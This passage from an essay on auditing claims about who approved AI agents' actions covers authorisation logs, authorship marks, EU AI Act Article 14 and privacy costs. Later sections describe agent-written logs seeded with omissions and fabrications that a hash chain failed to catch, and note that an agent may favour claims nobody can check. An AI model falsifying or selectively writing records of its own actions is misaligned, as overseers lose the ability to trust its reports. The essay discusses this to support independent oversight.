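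An assistant with access to such a record could avoid the common false claim that someone approved a specific action when they had given only general permission. If the manager gave the agent general permission in January, the assistant could accurately say "in January, you gave the agent permission to delete files in this project", but not "you approved this deletion on 3 March".

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented firm to show how separate records can settle a dispute. The firm says a person approves every external email, and its policy requires a grant for each one with an attachment. On 6 March, its agent sends an email with an attachment to a press address. The agent's log shows a confirmation under a user's name, and the mail system's log shows that the email went out. But the authorisation server's log shows no grant for it. If that log is complete, the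 email broke the policy and the firm's claim is false, even if the user clicked "yes" and meant it.

In the same example, Zhao notes that even with a valid grant, the records can't show what the user understood. Someone who taps "approve" on their phone without reading creates a valid record of an approval they may not remember or recognise. The three designs are also proposals, not user trials, so they provide no evidence on whether people read a signed request more carefully than an ordinary prompt.

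### Marks on AI-written text

Word processors could record authorship in a similar way, by marking each passage as typed, pasted from an AI or changed after pasting. Participants' mistakes in the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues suggest that people need such a record.

Marks would show who wrote the words much more reliably than who had the idea. If someone writes a sentence about a chatbot's idea and later claims the idea as their own, a mark would correctly show that they typed the sentence, which could seem to confirm the mistaken claim. Keeping the chat with the document would help more because it shows who suggested what.

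Heavily edited text is also hard to label fairly. If someone changes six words in an AI's ten-word sentence, labeling it as either the person's or the AI's would be misleading, and a label such as "mixed" would soon cover most of the document. No study appears to have tested whether labels of any kind help people judge claims about their own writing months later.

### A second checker and the EU AI Act

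A second person can help when the first has no useful memory of the work, provided they look at the evidence and not just at the first person's answer. A colleague who reads the same AI summary and finds it plausible adds almost nothing. Looking at the evidence doesn't guarantee a correct judgement either, since experienced radiologists followed false suggestions even while looking at the mammograms.

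Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems (current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*). If such a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature, the organisation using it can't act on the result until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum work on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

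The rest of Article 14 more generally requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I. The Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). An AI office assistant that describes people's old decisions falls under Article 14 only if its use makes it high-risk.

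Where Article 14 does apply, it will be difficult to show that a company has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains a challenge to define clear standards for effective oversight, or for when overseers recognise their own automation bias. Awareness of that bias may also achieve little by itself, since training and general warnings have had weak results. But Article 14 also provides for safeguards that developers build into the system. One would be to ask for the person's own account before showing them the AI's claim, and an inspector could easily check whether a system does this.

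### Reasons that only one person knows

People who rely on the person named can fairly object that records are incomplete. A log may show that a manager approved a deletion but not that a client had asked for it, and the manager may be the only one who knows about the request.

Asking the manager is right in that case, but the answer should be filed as what they remembered in June, not as the reason in March. As the photograph experiment showed, even a sincere explanation is weak evidence. Rule 803(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes a similar distinction. It lets a court hear what someone said about their motive or plan at the time they had it, but generally not a later statement of memory offered to prove what the person remembers.

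A better solution is to ask for a one-line explanation with each important approval. A line such as "The client asked us to remove it" takes a few seconds to write, could prevent an argument months later, and may help the manager remember the decision. But if the system asks for a reason for every approval, people will soon start typing filler such as "as discussed".

### Records with gaps, and records the AI wrote

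A second objection is that the records may be no more reliable than the person's memory. Logs get lost, people approve things in conversations that nobody records, and an agent often writes the only account of its own actions.

Zhao describes a test that shows why the last problem is serious. Researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. The log had a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. The chain exposed none of the 28 faults because it detects only changes to what has already been written, not entries that were false from the start or never written. A log kept outside the agent's software exposed all of them.

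Zhao recommends a second source of records, such as a mail system or an authorisation server, that the agent and the team running it don't control. For the deletion, this could be the file server, which can record which account deleted the folder and when. An agent that benefits from being believed could favour claims that nobody can check.

When records are incomplete, the verdict should stay open. In another part of Zhao's example, one hour of the authorisation server's log is lost during a move to new storage. An email sent in that hour has no surviving approval, and nobody can tell whether the approval never existed or its record was lost with the log. Zhao classes the case as undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate fault. An office would do the equivalent by writing "we can't establish who approved this". That may be uncomfortable when a client wants an answer, but asking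 the manager again until they say yes would only hide the gap in the records.

### The cost in privacy and time

Detailed records of who approved what also let an employer watch its staff more closely, and they can expose private information if someone steals them. The IETF draft says systems should reveal as little personal information as possible and shouldn't log full access tokens, the digital passes that agents use. Zhao suggests the second record should contain only what is needed to settle the question, with limits on who can see it and how long the organisation keeps it.

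Keeping less information can make a record less useful. For example, a system could store a fingerprint of each deleted file instead of the file itself. That would prove which file the manager had approved for deletion, as long as someone still had a copy to compare it with. Without a copy, nobody could tell from the fingerprint whether the file held test data or a customer's medical history. An organisation therefore has to decide which details it would need in a dispute before it deletes the rest. The folder names and the wording of the request would usually be enough.

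If the procedure takes five minutes per claim and an assistant makes 20 claims a day about someone's work, checking them all would take an hour and 40 minutes a day. Most people would stop within a week, or type "nothing" in the first box to get to the next screen.

It would be more realistic to use the full procedure only for the few claims that could do lasting harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts could show whether the user will be able to undo an action, and the same information could determine how carefully to check a claim about that action. If the deleted folder has a working backup, a link to the entry for 3 March is probably enough. If the deletion is permanent, a five-minute check is worthwhile, although it would be much better to do it before the agent deletes anything.
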